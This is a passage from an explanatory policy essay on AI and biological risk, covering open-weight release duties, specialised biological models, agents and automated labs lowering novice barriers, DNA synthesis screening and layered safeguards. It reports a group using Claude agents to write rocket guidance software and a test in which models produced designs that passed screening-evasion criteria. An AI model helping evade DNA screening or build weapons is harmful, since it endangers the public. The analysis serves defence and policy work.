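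Developers of open-weight models have to act before release, by testing their models, removing dangerous material from training data, or holding back models that give serious help with causing harm. Governments could apply the same requirements to all developers, which would reduce the advantage of being the most permissive.

### Specialised biological models

Besides chatbots and agents, scientists use AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, which can design biological parts or predict how a change will affect an organism. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that in August a Stanford team announced it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. It was the first time anyone had used the technology to create an organism not found in nature.

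Researchers at six universities have warned that current models could help design dangerous viruses or predict how pathogens will evolve. They also said that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A novice-pathway restriction leaves out these models because they have traditionally required expertise to use. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that a general AI agent could reduce the expertise needed by choosing and running the models for the user.

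The company behind the agent may restrict questions about weapons but allow ordinary data analysis, while the scientists behind the biological model may have no safeguards. Neither would necessarily see the whole project. Safety assessments before release would partly close this gap, as would tighter control of training data that links a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility. For the most capable biological models, developers could also limit downloads and require users to work through a monitored service.

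Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts think systems built for a single research purpose, such as Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, may be safer than agents that plan and act by themselves. But a specialised tool may be fairly safe when only a few people can operate it, and less so when an agent can operate it for anyone.

### When machines do the novice's part

The 2025 threat model assumes a person who asks for advice and then does the work. But an AI agent can take over the planning and computing, and an automated laboratory, where robots run experiments that customers specify remotely, can take over some of the physical work. A novice's lack of skill becomes less of a safeguard as these systems perform more of the steps.

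Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice with a model has a 90% chance of getting sound advice, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work competently and a 50% chance of obtaining suitable materials. If a project requires all three and the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.9%. An automated laboratory that raised the chance of competent work to 40% would raise the overall chance to 18%, a twentyfold increase without any improvement in the AI model. A null result from a trial in which novices did all the bench work therefore can't rule out a pathway that includes automation.

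In a case outside biology, Anthropic reports that a group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group ran several copies at once, assigning research to one, programming to another and review to a third. Its field test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and Anthropic had no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Agents could do much of the office work, but the group still had to build and test the rocket.

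Biology has a similar physical barrier, which automated laboratories could lower. Their operators can help by verifying customers, reviewing proposed experiments and refusing orders they don't understand. An operator has an advantage over an AI developer because it sees what the customer wants to make, not just what the customer asks about. That advantage shrinks if someone splits a project among several laboratories, so operators would need a way to compare suspicious orders.

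Developers should also retest the scoping claim when automation improves. In 2025, Anthropic promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the pathway is. Automation could change all three, even if the developer hasn't released a new model.

### Safeguards outside the model

Some protections apply whichever model a person uses. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Such screening covers novices, many experts and users of open-weight models, if they must order DNA from a company that screens. It does little against a state that can make its own DNA.

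AI may also weaken the screening. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 produced designs that met all the graders' criteria, including getting past screening, for 2 of 10 targets, and Mythos 5.1 did so for 1 of 10. These low scores are only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether a design would work and plans to stop using it. The university researchers quoted by Bettelheim and Owens also warn that biological models can generate sequences that screening software misses. Screening companies therefore have to update their methods as AI developers update theirs.

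Two layers of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. If a model's safeguards stop 80% of attempts and DNA screening independently stops 80% of the rest, 4% get through. But people who get past the model's safeguards may use the model to help them evade screening. If screening then stops only half of them, 10% get through. A developer shouldn't assume the layers are independent without testing them together.

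Controls on materials work at a later stage. Governments can license laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, restrict who may enter, and require records of what they store and transfer. These rules apply whether or not a person has used AI. They make it harder for an outsider to carry out a good plan, but are weaker against an insider who already has permission to handle the material. This is one reason trained people deserve separate attention.

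Police and intelligence agencies can act on intent, which a classifier usually can't determine from a technical question. They can connect a suspicious purchase with a threat, a false identity or an unexplained laboratory. AI companies can help by sharing what they find. Anthropic says it shared findings from its first biological case with government authorities and affected AI companies, and it argues that AI providers now see research activity that even governments don't know about.

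Such reports need careful handling, because malicious users are so rare that even an accurate warning system could flag far more legitimate scientists than attackers. Investigators would need other evidence before treating a flagged scientist as a suspect. They would also need sources beyond AI companies, because those companies can't see what someone asks an open-weight model running on a private computer.
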